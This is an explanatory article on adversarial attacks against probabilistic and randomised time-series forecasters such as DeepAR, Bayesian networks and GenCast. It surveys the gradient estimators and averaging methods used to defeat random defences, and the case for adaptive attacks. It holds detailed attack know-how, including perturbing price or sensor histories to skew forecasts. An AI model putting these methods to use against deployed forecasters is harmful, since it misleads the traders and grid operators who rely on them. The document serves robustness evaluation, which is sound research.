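# Randomised predictions as a defence against adversarial inputs to time-series forecasting models

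## What is a randomised forecast, and what does an attacker change?

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past values, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from last week's meter readings. Neural networks now do much of this forecasting in power grids, manufacturing and finance. As with neural networks that classify images, an attacker can cause large errors in their output by making small, deliberately chosen changes to the input.

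Some forecasting networks are random by design, so the same history produces a different forecast on each run. This might make them harder to attack, because an attacker can't know in advance which forecast the model will produce. Or it might give no protection, because the attacker can target the average forecast instead. Researchers have tested the idea mostly on image classifiers and only occasionally on forecasters, and results from one may not apply to the other.

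### From one number to many paths

A forecaster is a function from past values to future ones. In the usual setup, described in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026), a fixed-length window slides along the series. The values inside the window are the input, and the values just after it are the target. A point forecaster gives one number for each future step. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to bring the forecasts close to the actual values, usually by minimising the mean squared error.

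A probabilistic forecaster gives a probability distribution over the future values instead. A shop deciding how much stock to hold needs to know how high demand might plausibly go, and a single best guess leaves that out. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, described the Amazon model of that name, which later became the usual target for attacks on probabilistic forecasts. DeepAR is a recurrent network: it processes the history one step at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises everything so far. In symbols,

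$$h_t = h(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, c_t), \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(h_t), \sigma(h_t)^2\big)$$

where $z$ is the series, $h_t$ the hidden state, and $c_t$ side information such as the hour of the day. The network computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ from the hidden state. (For sales counts the model swaps the bell curve for a distribution over whole numbers.)

While $t$ lies in the past, $z_{t-1}$ is a recorded value. Once the forecast begins, there is no recorded value, so the model draws one and feeds it back in as if it were a real reading. Suppose the network gives a mean of 50 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 4 for one o'clock, and the draw is 53. With 53 as the latest reading, the network might give a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 5 for two o'clock. The next draw might be 49, and the process continues to the end of the day. Each run produces a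 new sample path, which is a randomly drawn sequence of future values.

Salinas and colleagues drew 200 paths for each DeepAR forecast. In their electricity and traffic tests, each path covered 24 hours and started from 168 hours of history, and they used the median of the paths at each hour as the point forecast. The paths also carry information that separate error bars for each hour would lose, because a high draw at one step raises the later ones. When they shuffled the drawn values among paths for weekly Amazon sales data, forecasts of nine-week totals became less well calibrated.

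Users rarely act on a single path. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) treat the useful output as the average of some statistic over many paths, such as the return on a share over ten days or the probability that its price touches a set level. They needed at least 1,000 paths before their stock model matched the trading gains of an ordinary point forecaster. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so when users pool more paths, less randomness remains that could protect the figure they act on. For a given history, the mean and standard deviation of the first draw are fixed. An attacker who changes the history changes the distribution from which every path is drawn.

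### Where the randomness enters

DeepAR's weights are fixed after training, and its only randomness is in the output distribution. A stochastic neural network introduces randomness earlier, in its weights, its internal signals or the input itself, so its output for a fixed input varies from run to run.

A Bayesian neural network draws a new set of weights for each prediction. It draws them from a posterior, which is the distribution over the weights after seeing the training data. Exact posteriors can't be computed for networks of useful size, so people use approximations. The one that needs the least computation uses dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on, ran the network many times on the same input, and took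 the average as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. They proved that this approximates sampling from the posterior of a particular Bayesian model.

One of their tests used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training data, the network gave an absurd forecast whether dropout was on or off. With dropout off, it gave the forecast with full confidence. Leaving dropout on sampled the weights and produced wide error bars, which flagged the forecast as unreliable but did not correct it.

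The uncertainty in the weights is a different thing from the uncertainty in DeepAR's draws. *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (2017), which applies dropout sampling to forecasting, splits the variance of a prediction into model uncertainty, which reflects ignorance of the right weights, and inherent noise, the scatter in the data themselves. Weight sampling estimates model uncertainty. DeepAR's output distribution describes the scatter around a forecast whose weights it takes as settled. (The Uber work adds a further source of error, for series unlike anything in the training data.)

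Noise can also be added to the signals passing between a network's layers. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) proposes this as a defence, using extra layers that add random noise and averaging the predictions from several runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one strong attack cut an unprotected classifier's accuracy from 92% to below 10%, while the noisy version was still 86% accurate. That figure is weaker evidence of robustness if the attack did not take the noise into account. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) proposes learning during training how much noise each layer should receive, and combines this with adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs produced by an attack.

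That method can also add noise to the weights, which makes it harder to distinguish from a Bayesian network. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) distinguishes noise in the internal signals from noise in the weights, but where the noise is added is a separate question from why it is added. A Bayesian posterior spreads the weights according to how uncertain the data leave them, while noise injected for defence need not represent that uncertainty.

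The last place randomness can enter is the input. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) add random noise to many copies of the history at prediction time and pool the resulting forecasts, a defence known as randomised smoothing. They also try training the forecaster on noisy inputs, known as randomised training. Both methods are meant only to protect the model, whereas output distributions and Bayesian weights came out of the study of uncertainty, and any protection they give against an attacker is a by-product. These sources of randomness can be combined freely. A smoothed DeepAR, for example, has both random inputs and random outputs.

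### What the attacker controls

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to the input history $x$, chosen to make the forecast wrong. The attacker acts after training and does not alter the model. The attack budget is the largest perturbation allowed, measured by a stated norm, which is a rule for assigning a single size to a list of changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, make the general point that calling a model robust requires first specifying the set of perturbations it should withstand. For images, this set approximates the changes a person would not notice. For share prices, the reason to keep changes small is more practical. Dang-Nhu and colleagues imagine a trader who moves the recorded price by buying and then selling, for whom a larger change costs more and draws more attention.

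A targeted attack aims at a chosen value. On electricity data the same team set the target half as high again as the model's original forecast for the eighteenth hour, or half as low. For a probabilistic forecaster the problem reads

$$\min_{\delta}\; \phi\big(\mathbb{E}[\chi(Y)],\, t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \eta$$

Here $Y$ is a path drawn after the history is changed to $x+\delta$, $\chi$ is the statistic of interest, $t$ is the target, $\phi$ measures the distance between them, and $\eta$ is the budget. The expectation is an average over random paths, so finding the best $\delta$ requires additional methods.

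An untargeted attacker tries only to do as much damage as possible, which this literature defines in two ways. Su and colleagues maximise the error against the values that actually occurred. Yoon and colleagues define the worst perturbation as the one that moves the forecast furthest from the clean forecast, which is what the model would have predicted without the attack. Moving the forecast does not always increase its error, because lowering a clean forecast that was too high may make it more accurate. However, an attacker working in real time does not yet know the true future values, and can only use the model's clean forecast as a reference.

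Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its weights. A black-box attack has no access to the model's internals, so a common version builds the perturbation on a substitute model and relies on it transferring to the target. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two. An image classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened by adversarial training kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transferred attacks. When the model is randomised, an attacker may know the weights and still ignore the noise. An adaptive attack is designed against the defended model, including its randomness.

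### Two standard attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step gradient-sign attack on image classifiers. The gradient of the model's error with respect to the input gives, for each input value, the rate at which the error grows as that value rises. The attacker computes it once, then moves every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the error:

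$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

For a forecaster, $L$ is usually the squared error. The attack works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a forecast is a weighted sum of 168 hourly readings, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who moves each reading by one unit in the harmful direction shifts the forecast by 168 × 0.05 = 8.4 units. If each reading instead moves one unit up or down at random, the forecast typically shifts by only about 0.65 units, because most of the changes cancel.

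The same cancellation gives reason to doubt that adding noise is a good defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits with random noise added, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of gradient-sign examples, about the same as the 89% for a network trained normally. Adversarial training reduced the rate to about 18%. The experiment used images and added noise only during training, so it does not show whether pooling many noisy predictions would help.

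Projected gradient descent repeats the gradient-sign step. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step, moves the result to the nearest allowed point if it is outside the budget, and recomputes the gradient for the next step. The basic iterative method does the same but starts from the unaltered input. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that it ended at nearly the same error every time. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better. They tested only image classifiers, so the result may not hold for randomised forecasters.

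Unlike separate images, consecutive windows of a time series overlap. Two consecutive 168-hour windows share 167 readings, so an attack that treats each window separately may raise the Tuesday noon reading by 2% in one window and lower it by 1% in the next. An attacker cannot make both changes to a single record. Su and colleagues therefore require one change per time stamp, shared by every window that contains it, which leaves the attacker less freedom. Results without that rule still apply to an attack on a single forecast, but they probably overstate what an attacker could do to a live series over many forecasts.

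### Measuring the budget and the damage

A change of two kilowatts means little to a factory and a lot to a flat. For this reason Dang-Nhu and colleagues divide each change by the value it alters before combining them:

$$\|\delta\|_x = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{x_i}\right)^2}$$

Yoon and colleagues use the same relative norm. An attacker who spreads a budget $\eta$ evenly over $k$ values can change each by a fraction $\eta/\sqrt{k}$. A budget of 0.016 allows a change of 1.6% to a single value, about 0.51% to each of ten, 0.16% to each of a hundred, or roughly 0.1% to each of the 241 daily prices in the stock model's input.

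The electricity experiments used larger budgets in this norm, up to 1.0, which is enough to change each of 168 hourly readings by 7.7% or to reduce a single reading to zero. The norm is undefined where a reading is zero, because it divides by that reading, and it allows almost no absolute change to readings close to zero.

The common measure of the damage is normalised deviation (ND), the sum of absolute forecast errors divided by the sum of absolute reference values. Three hours of invented demand illustrate the calculation.

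| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Sum of errors | ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual demand | 100 | 80 | 120 | | |
| Forecast, clean input | 95 | 84 | 117 | 12 | 0.04 |
| Forecast, attacked input | 80 | 66 | 104 | 50 | 0.17 |
| Constant forecast of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0.13 |

The reference values here are the actual demand values, which add up to 300. If the clean forecast is the reference instead, the attacked forecast scores 46/296, or about 0.16, which measures how far the attack moved the forecast rather than how wrong the forecast was. An ND score under attack also has to be compared with the clean score on the same dataset. Salinas and colleagues reported clean scores of 0.07 on electricity and 0.17 on traffic, so an attacked score of 0.17 would mean serious harm on the electricity data but none on the traffic data.

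The last row of the table shows why clean error and error under attack should be reported together. A forecaster that ignores its input is immune to perturbation, and its error under attack is lower than the real model's (0.13 versus 0.17), but without an attack its error is three times as large. Noise can have a milder form of the same effect because it blurs the history the forecast depends on. Yoon and colleagues found that smoothing a DeepAR model usually helped against moderate and large perturbations but could make forecasts slightly worse when the perturbation was small.

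Published comparisons do not always report enough to judge an attack or a defence. Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack*, attacked seven kinds of point forecaster. For one of them, trained on power consumption, the root mean squared error rose from 0.03 on clean inputs to 0.26 under the one-step attack, but only to 0.18 under projected gradient descent. This is odd because projected gradient descent, an iterated attack, should be at least about as strong as the one-step attack at an equal budget. The gap may come from the settings, since Galib and Bashyal tuned budgets and step sizes separately for each attack and model. Adversarial training then reduced the error under the one-step attack from 0.26 to 0.06. However, they appear to have tested the retrained network on perturbed inputs made for the old one, which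 is an easier test than a fresh attack, and their tables do not give the retrained network's error on clean inputs.

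## How can an attacker optimise against a forecast that is random?

An attacker facing a point forecaster follows the gradient of the error. A probabilistic forecaster such as DeepAR draws a new sample path on every run, so the gradient of one run's error applies only to that run. Dang-Nhu and colleagues instead attacked the average over many paths, which does not depend on the particular paths drawn. As far as they knew, nobody had previously attacked a network that outputs a sequence of probability distributions.

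### A statistic, a target and a trade-off

The attacker starts by choosing a statistic $\chi$ of the sample path, ideally the number on which the user of the forecast will act. In the stock experiments this was the ten-day return, meaning the predicted price on the tenth day divided by the last known price, minus one. In the electricity experiments it was consumption in the eighteenth hour. The attacker then sets a target $t$ for the expected value of the statistic and minimises

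$$\|\delta\| + c\,\phi\big(\mathbb{E}[\chi(Y)],\,t\big)$$

with the same symbols as before. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pulls the expected forecast towards the target. The weight $c$ sets how much perturbation the attacker will accept in exchange for getting closer.

Gradient descent handles a penalty of this kind more easily than a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, but the attacker can't know in advance which value of $c$ will give a perturbation of the permitted size. So Dang-Nhu and colleagues ran the attack with nine values of $c$ between 0.01 and 1,000,000 on the stock data, and with 18 values between 0.1 and 300 on the electricity data. They kept the perturbation that came closest to the target without exceeding the permitted size. Each run took 1,000 gradient steps, with 50 sample paths per step.

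The stock model takes daily returns as its input, while a trader can only move prices. The attacker can still work out how each price affects the forecast, because the formula that converts prices to returns is smooth and can be differentiated. Small price changes matter partly because raising one day's price by 1% adds about one percentage point to that day's return and takes about one percentage point off the next day's.

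### Why the gradient is hard to compute

Each step of the attack requires $\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\chi(Y)]$, the rate at which the expected statistic changes as each past value changes. For a forecast one step ahead, the expected value is the mean that the network outputs, so the attacker can differentiate it directly.

The difficulty begins at the second step, because the model feeds its first draw back in, so the hidden state and the next mean and standard deviation all depend on that draw. By the eighteenth hour, the expected consumption is an integral over 17 earlier draws that have all passed through a nonlinear network, and it has no formula. The attacker can estimate its value by averaging over simulated paths, but a simulated path is only a list of numbers and doesn't show how each draw depends on the input. If the model drew 53 kilowatts for one o'clock, the effect of a slightly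 higher noon reading on that draw is undefined until someone specifies how the model turns randomness into a draw.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared two ways round the problem, both much older than the attack. One avoids the question, and the other answers it.

### Two estimators

The score-function estimator never differentiates the path. It asks how a change to the history would alter the probability of the path. Write $q(y \mid x+\delta)$ for the density that the model gives to a path $y$ after the attacker has changed the history $x$ by $\delta$. Then

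$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\chi(Y)] = \int \chi(y)\,\nabla_\delta\, q(y \mid x+\delta)\,dy = \mathbb{E}\big[\chi(Y)\,\nabla_\delta \log q(Y \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

The first equality moves the gradient inside the integral, which is valid when the density changes smoothly with the input. The second uses the identity $\nabla q = q\,\nabla \log q$ to turn the integral back into an average over paths. The attacker can estimate the gradient by drawing paths, multiplying each path's statistic by the gradient of its log density, and averaging the products. The log density is easy to compute because it is the sum of the log densities of the individual draws, and the network outputs each draw's mean and standard deviation.

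The reparameterisation estimator specifies how each draw comes about. The attacker draws standard normal noise $\xi_i$ for every future step and then computes

$$y_i = \mu(h_i) + \sigma(h_i)\,\xi_i$$

The resulting paths have the same distribution as before. With the noise held fixed, however, the whole path is an ordinary function of the history, $Y = g(x+\delta, \xi)$. The attacker can differentiate every part of it, including the feedback of each draw into the next hidden state. The distribution of the noise does not depend on $\delta$, so the gradient passes straight through the average:

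$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\chi(g(x+\delta,\xi))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\delta\,\chi(g(x+\delta,\xi))\big]$$

This answers the question about the 53-kilowatt draw. If the mean was 50 and the standard deviation 4, the noise behind the draw was 0.75. If a higher noon reading raises the mean to 50.2 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the same noise gives a draw of 53.2.

### A worked example

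For example, a one-step-ahead forecaster might use the latest reading $x$ to predict a mean of $0.8x$ and a standard deviation of 2. With $x = 10$, the mean forecast is 8, and its true gradient is 0.8 because raising $x$ by one unit raises the mean by 0.8.

Under reparameterisation, the draw is $Y = 0.8x + 2\xi$. Its derivative with respect to $x$ is 0.8 for every value of $\xi$, so a single draw gives the exact derivative of the expected forecast.

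For the score function, the log density is $-(y-0.8x)^2/8$ plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to $x$ is $0.2(y - 0.8x)$, which equals $0.4\xi$. One draw therefore gives the estimate

$$Y \times 0.4\xi = (8 + 2\xi)(0.4\xi) = 3.2\xi + 0.8\xi^2$$

Four possible draws show how widely this varies.

| Noise $\xi$ | Draw $Y$ | Score-function estimate | Reparameterised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
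| −1 | 6 | −2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 9.6 | 0.8 |

The score-function estimate is right on average, since $\xi$ averages zero and $\xi^2$ averages one. But its variance is $3.2^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2 = 11.52$, so its standard deviation is about 3.4, more than four times the gradient. To reduce the standard error to 10% of the gradient, or 0.08, the attacker needs $11.52 / 0.08^2 = 1{,}800$ draws.

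The attacker can avoid most of that variance. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) points out that subtracting a constant from the statistic leaves the estimator correct on average, because the gradient of the log density averages zero. Subtracting the mean forecast of 8 removes the $3.2\xi$ term and cuts the number of draws needed from 1,800 to 200.

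Output noise alone does not protect the mean forecast. In the example, an attacker who lowers $x$ from 10 to 9 lowers the mean forecast from 8 to 7.2, just as if the model were a point forecaster that returned $0.8x$. Doubling the output noise would not change this shift. A user who acted on one draw might not notice a shift of 0.8, because the forecast has a standard deviation of 2. But averaging 200 paths reduces the standard error to 0.14, so the user will see the shift clearly and take it for information about the future.

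In real forecasters the spread usually depends on the history too, which makes the reparameterised gradient inexact. If the standard deviation were $0.2x$, which is still 2 at $x = 10$, each draw would give a gradient of $0.8 + 0.2\xi$, and averaging seven draws would be enough for the same 10% accuracy.

### When reparameterisation has the advantage

The gap between the estimators arises because the score-function estimator uses only the final value of the statistic, not the route by which an input affected it. Every random element of the path therefore adds noise to the estimate, even elements that the input barely affects. According to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015), the variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables, which is a problem for a 24-hour path. Reparameterisation follows the route from input to output and leaves out whatever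 the input does not affect. Mohamed and colleagues explain that the function's steepest slope limits the variance of this estimator, and that this limit does not rise with the number of inputs.

The bound on the reparameterised gradient's variance can still be high. In many time-series problems, small early differences grow over repeated steps, and *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* gives this as a case where the reparameterised gradient also has high variance. Theory therefore doesn't guarantee that this gradient will have the lower variance on a recurrent forecaster over a long horizon.

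It also fails on statistics that jump. One statistic that Dang-Nhu and colleagues list is whether a share price reaches a set limit within ten days, which is 0 or 1 for each path. A tiny change to a path almost never alters that value, so the reparameterised gradient is zero even when the probability of reaching the limit is moving. Forecasts of whole-number sales have the same problem, because a draw can jump from three units to four but can't move smoothly between them. The score-function estimator handles both cases. A forecaster with whole-number outputs therefore denies the attacker the more efficient estimator and leaves the less efficient one available. The attack becomes slower, but there is still a gradient to follow. (The published attacks used only smooth statistics, so nobody has measured the extra cost on a forecaster of this kind.)

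### Tests on share prices

For the stock experiments, Dang-Nhu and colleagues used daily prices of companies in the S&P 500 index from 1990 to 2000. For each of eight test years, they trained a recurrent network with bell-curve outputs on the previous three years of data. Each input was 241 daily prices, and each forecast covered the next 10. The test sets contained about a million sequences in total.

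The first experiment turned the model's forecasts into trading decisions. The decision was "buy" if the 95% confidence interval for the expected return lay entirely above a threshold, "sell" if it lay entirely below, and "uncertain" otherwise. The threshold was the actual average return across all the stocks. With 10,000 paths per forecast, the interval was only about 0.01 wide, so the model's randomness had very little effect on the decision. The attacker tried to turn every "buy" or "uncertain" into "sell", and every "sell" or "uncertain" into "buy", by aiming for an expected return 0.03 beyond the threshold.

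At a budget of 0.1, which allows a 10% change to one price or a change of about 0.64% to each of the 241 prices, the reparameterised attack succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function attack. This supports the variance argument on a real recurrent network, at least over ten steps. It also shows how much a robustness score depends on the estimator, since someone who had tried only the score-function attack would have overestimated the model's robustness.

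The second experiment measured the returns of a simulated trader who bought the ten stocks with the highest predicted ten-day returns and sold short the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, this strategy gained about 9.6 per thousand. The attacker, allowed to alter every input, tried to reverse the ranking. Budgets of around 0.01 began to affect some forecasts, and a budget of 0.016 turned the gain into a loss. Spread over the whole history, a budget of 0.01 changes each price by about 0.06%.

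Those thresholds are very low, but two features of the design favour the attacker. The strategy makes little profit, so a modest reshuffling of the ranking can eliminate it. More seriously, the attack computed each target from the stock's subsequent return and pushed the forecast in the opposite direction. A real manipulator would not know next week's prices, so the experiment shows how fragile the ranking is in the worst case and probably overstates what a trader could do. The buy-or-sell experiment is less open to this objection because its attacker needed to know only the model's own forecasts and a general threshold.

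### Tests on electricity demand

The electricity data came from 370 households. Dang-Nhu and colleagues took a DeepAR model that other programmers had trained on data up to August 2014 and attacked its forecasts for September. The model predicted 24 hours of consumption from the previous 168. In each of 2,590 test sequences, the attacker tried to move the forecast to 50% above or below its original value.

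With reparameterised gradients and a budget of 1.0, the attack lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the sequences. It again did better than the score-function version. Raising forecasts was harder than lowering them. At a budget of 0.8, the median increase was about 15% and the median decrease was 20%. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the dataset, since it did not appear in the stock experiments.

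A budget of 1.0 is large, more than 60 times the one that caused trading losses. Assuming the relative norm defined for prices also applies to electricity, where it is not restated, this budget is enough to change every reading by 7.7%, or each reading of the last day by 20%. A forecaster that copied the reading from the same hour a day earlier would do worse than DeepAR, because the attacker could set that one reading, and therefore the forecast, to zero. A 20% error at this budget shows that the attack works, but not that DeepAR is unusually fragile.

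The attacked forecasts followed the original forecast closely in the first hours and diverged from it later, as expected when the attack targets only the eighteenth hour. An operator who checked the early hours against actual demand might not notice the manipulation until late in the day. The attack required modest computation, with a batch of 256 sequences taking about three hours on one graphics card, or some 42 seconds per sequence.

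The two sets of experiments show that random outputs don't stop a white-box attacker. Neither set included an attack on a point forecaster at the same budgets, so we can't tell from them whether random outputs make the attack slightly harder or slightly easier.

### Another meaning of "Bayesian"

Dang-Nhu and colleagues also report attacks in a setting they call Bayesian, meaning that the forecast is conditional on a statement about the future, such as "the price on the tenth day will be at least 3". The network's weights are fixed, so it is not a Bayesian neural network. The model draws paths as usual and gives more weight to those that fit the statement. This is useful for pricing contracts that exist only if a share price crosses some barrier, or for filling gaps where a sensor failed.

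The attack also worked on conditional forecasts. When the model forecast the fifth day given a price on the tenth, about 80% of attacks succeeded at a budget of 0.1, close to the rate without the condition. The experiment used only the reparameterised version, because the score function would have needed another round of sampling for each path. The result does not show whether the attack would work on Bayesian neural networks.

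### Averaging over a defence's randomness

Reparameterisation works because the noise is independent of the input, so the attacker can draw it, hold it fixed, differentiate and average. The same is true of noise added to the history and of weights drawn from a posterior. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied the idea to image classifiers under the name expectation over transformation. If a defence applies a random transformation $r$ to its input before the model $f$ processes it, then

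$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f(r(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f(r(x))\big]$$

and the attacker estimates the right-hand side from a few fresh draws at every step. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes the same procedure for networks with random weights or internal signals. The attacker must know the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draws the defender will make.

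The average that the attacker should optimise depends on how people use the forecast. If a user averages many runs, the attacker should minimise the distance between the mean forecast and the target. Against a user who acts on one run, the attacker should minimise the average distance of single runs from the target. With squared distance, the second quantity equals the first plus the variance of the forecast, so the attacker in the single-run case also gains by reducing that variance.

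A test that skips the averaging can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In the earlier example, the forecast is a weighted sum of 168 readings with weights of +0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker who knows every sign can shift it by 8.4 units by moving each reading one unit. Suppose the defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each weight, independently on each run. The mean forecast is exactly as vulnerable as before, but the gradient from one run has the right sign for only about 60% of the readings.

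| Draws averaged per gradient | Readings moved the right way | Shift in the mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 79% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 99% | 8.3 |

Here the noise hides the direction of the attack but removes none of the damage it can do. A researcher who used a one-step attack with a single draw would report a shift of 1.7 units and wrongly conclude that the noise had removed four-fifths of the damage. Taking many small steps, with new noise at each, restores some of the attack's effect because the errors partly cancel between steps. How many draws an attack needs against a real network depends on the network and on how many runs the defender pools.

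### Defences that failed when the attack averaged

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image-classifier defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", which means they made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one in part. Randomness was the main obstacle to attacking two of the six.

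Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that switches off random units in each layer of the network, with probabilities that depend on how active the units are. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell to 0% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.031, about 8 levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. An adversarially trained network with no randomness kept 47% accuracy under the same limit. Besides averaging, Athalye and colleagues also fixed numerical errors in the defence that had made the gradients explode.

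The other defence resized each image at random and padded it with a random border. In its designers' strongest test, the attacker averaged over a small fixed set of sizes and positions, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack by drawing new sizes and positions at random at each step. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials. The earlier attack was weaker because its perturbations suited the fixed set and failed on other draws.

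Both examples are classifiers, so an attack succeeds once it pushes an image across the boundary between two labels. A forecaster has no such boundary, and an attack makes its predictions gradually worse. The identity behind the averaging holds for both kinds of model, but the drop to zero does not translate directly into an expected forecast error.

Weather forecasting provides closer evidence. Google's GenCast model starts each forecast from random noise and refines it over 40 steps. Forecasters run it several times to get a range of possible futures. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, say that this randomness makes effective perturbations harder to construct than for a deterministic model. Differentiating through all 40 steps was also too computationally demanding, so their white-box attack used a two-step approximation that covered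 both high and low noise levels. It drew fresh noise in each of its 50 optimisation rounds.

Imgrund and colleagues chose 100 large population centres and random target dates in 2022, and altered the weather data from two days before each date. They limited the added noise to at most 0.25% of the typical error in a short-range forecast. At that limit, the attack raised predicted wind speed at the target by an average of 30.7 metres per second and predicted temperature by 24.6 °C, measured on the median of five runs. Two earlier attacks on similar models, which sampled only one noise level, never reached the threshold for extreme wind or rain. When Imgrund and colleagues used that cruder method in their own attack, its effect fell to 59% of the original for wind and 34% for rain.

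An attack that modelled GenCast's randomness more faithfully did far more damage than one that did not, and testing with only the weaker attacks would have made the model look fairly safe. Some of the gain probably came from imitating the refinement process better rather than from averaging over noise. GenCast also takes in more than five million input values at a time, which gives an attacker far more values to alter than 168 meter readings do.

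### The case for adaptive attacks

A defence is robust only if no perturbation within the budget succeeds, so an attacker needs only one that does. Failed attacks are therefore weak evidence of robustness unless someone designed them to beat that particular defence. Athalye and colleagues argue that every proposed defence needs an adaptive attack, built after the defence is final and limited only by the stated budget and the attacker's stated knowledge. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. An evaluation that uses several attacks should count the most damaging one on each input, because a real attacker would choose that one.

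They also reject the idea that a defence succeeds by making attacks slower. If an attack takes ten seconds instead of one and does the same damage, the model is no more robust. By this standard, the 1,800 draws in the worked example add computing time but offer no protection. The argument is strongest for white-box attackers who have plenty of time. Someone trying to alter a live price feed before the next trade may not have that time, and an attacker without access to the weights must search by other means.

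Their paper lists five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients: one-step attacks do better than iterated ones, black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, attacks with an unlimited budget don't always succeed, random search finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss, and larger budgets do no more damage. Researchers who proposed randomised defences began checking for these signs routinely. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs even when its apparent robustness comes from hidden gradients. A randomised defence that passes the checklist therefore still needs to be tested against an attack that averages over the noise.

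The signs still help catch weak tests, including tests of forecasters with no randomness. Galib and Bashyal's power-consumption model shows the first sign, so its lower error under projected gradient descent does not measure how far an attacker could push the forecast.

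## Does sampling a network's weights make it harder to attack?

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and needs some adapting before it applies to forecasters. An attacker can average over DeepAR's random paths, which all come from one set of weights. In a Bayesian neural network, each draw of the weights is a different network that may have different weaknesses, and averaging the predictions could cancel some of them. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that the weaknesses cancel completely in an idealised limit. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, attacked Bayesian classifiers trained in four ways and found no meaningful protection in any of them.

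### Drawing weights from a posterior

Bayesian training starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights $w$ chosen before seeing the data $D$. Bayes' theorem combines it with the likelihood, which is the probability of the training data given a particular set of weights:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$$

Weights have a high posterior density if they fit the data well and are plausible under the prior. To turn these densities into probabilities, researchers would have to add up the likelihood times the prior over every possible setting of the weights, so they need approximations.

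Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to the true posterior. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high posterior density. The algorithm pushes the ball in a random direction, follows its path for several small steps, and usually keeps the end point as the next sample. With enough repetitions, the samples follow the exact posterior. The method needs so much computation that researchers rarely use it on networks with more than a few hundred thousand weights.

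Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The researcher picks a simple family of distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The usual family gives each weight an independent normal distribution, which is easy to sample from but ignores how the weights depend on each other. A newer version, function-space variational inference, works with the functions that the weights produce instead of the weights themselves. Dropout sampling also counts as variational inference, with a family in which units are either on or off.

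Whichever method supplies the samples, the prediction is an average over $n$ of them:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w \mid D)$$

The output $f$ is a list of class probabilities for a classifier and would be the predicted mean for a forecaster. An average over a hundred or more samples usually changes little from run to run.

Weight sampling could protect this average in two ways. The averaged function may be less sensitive to small changes in the input than a single network is, which would help even against an attacker who knew every draw. The attacker's perturbation may also be fitted to the networks they drew, and so work less well on the networks the user draws.

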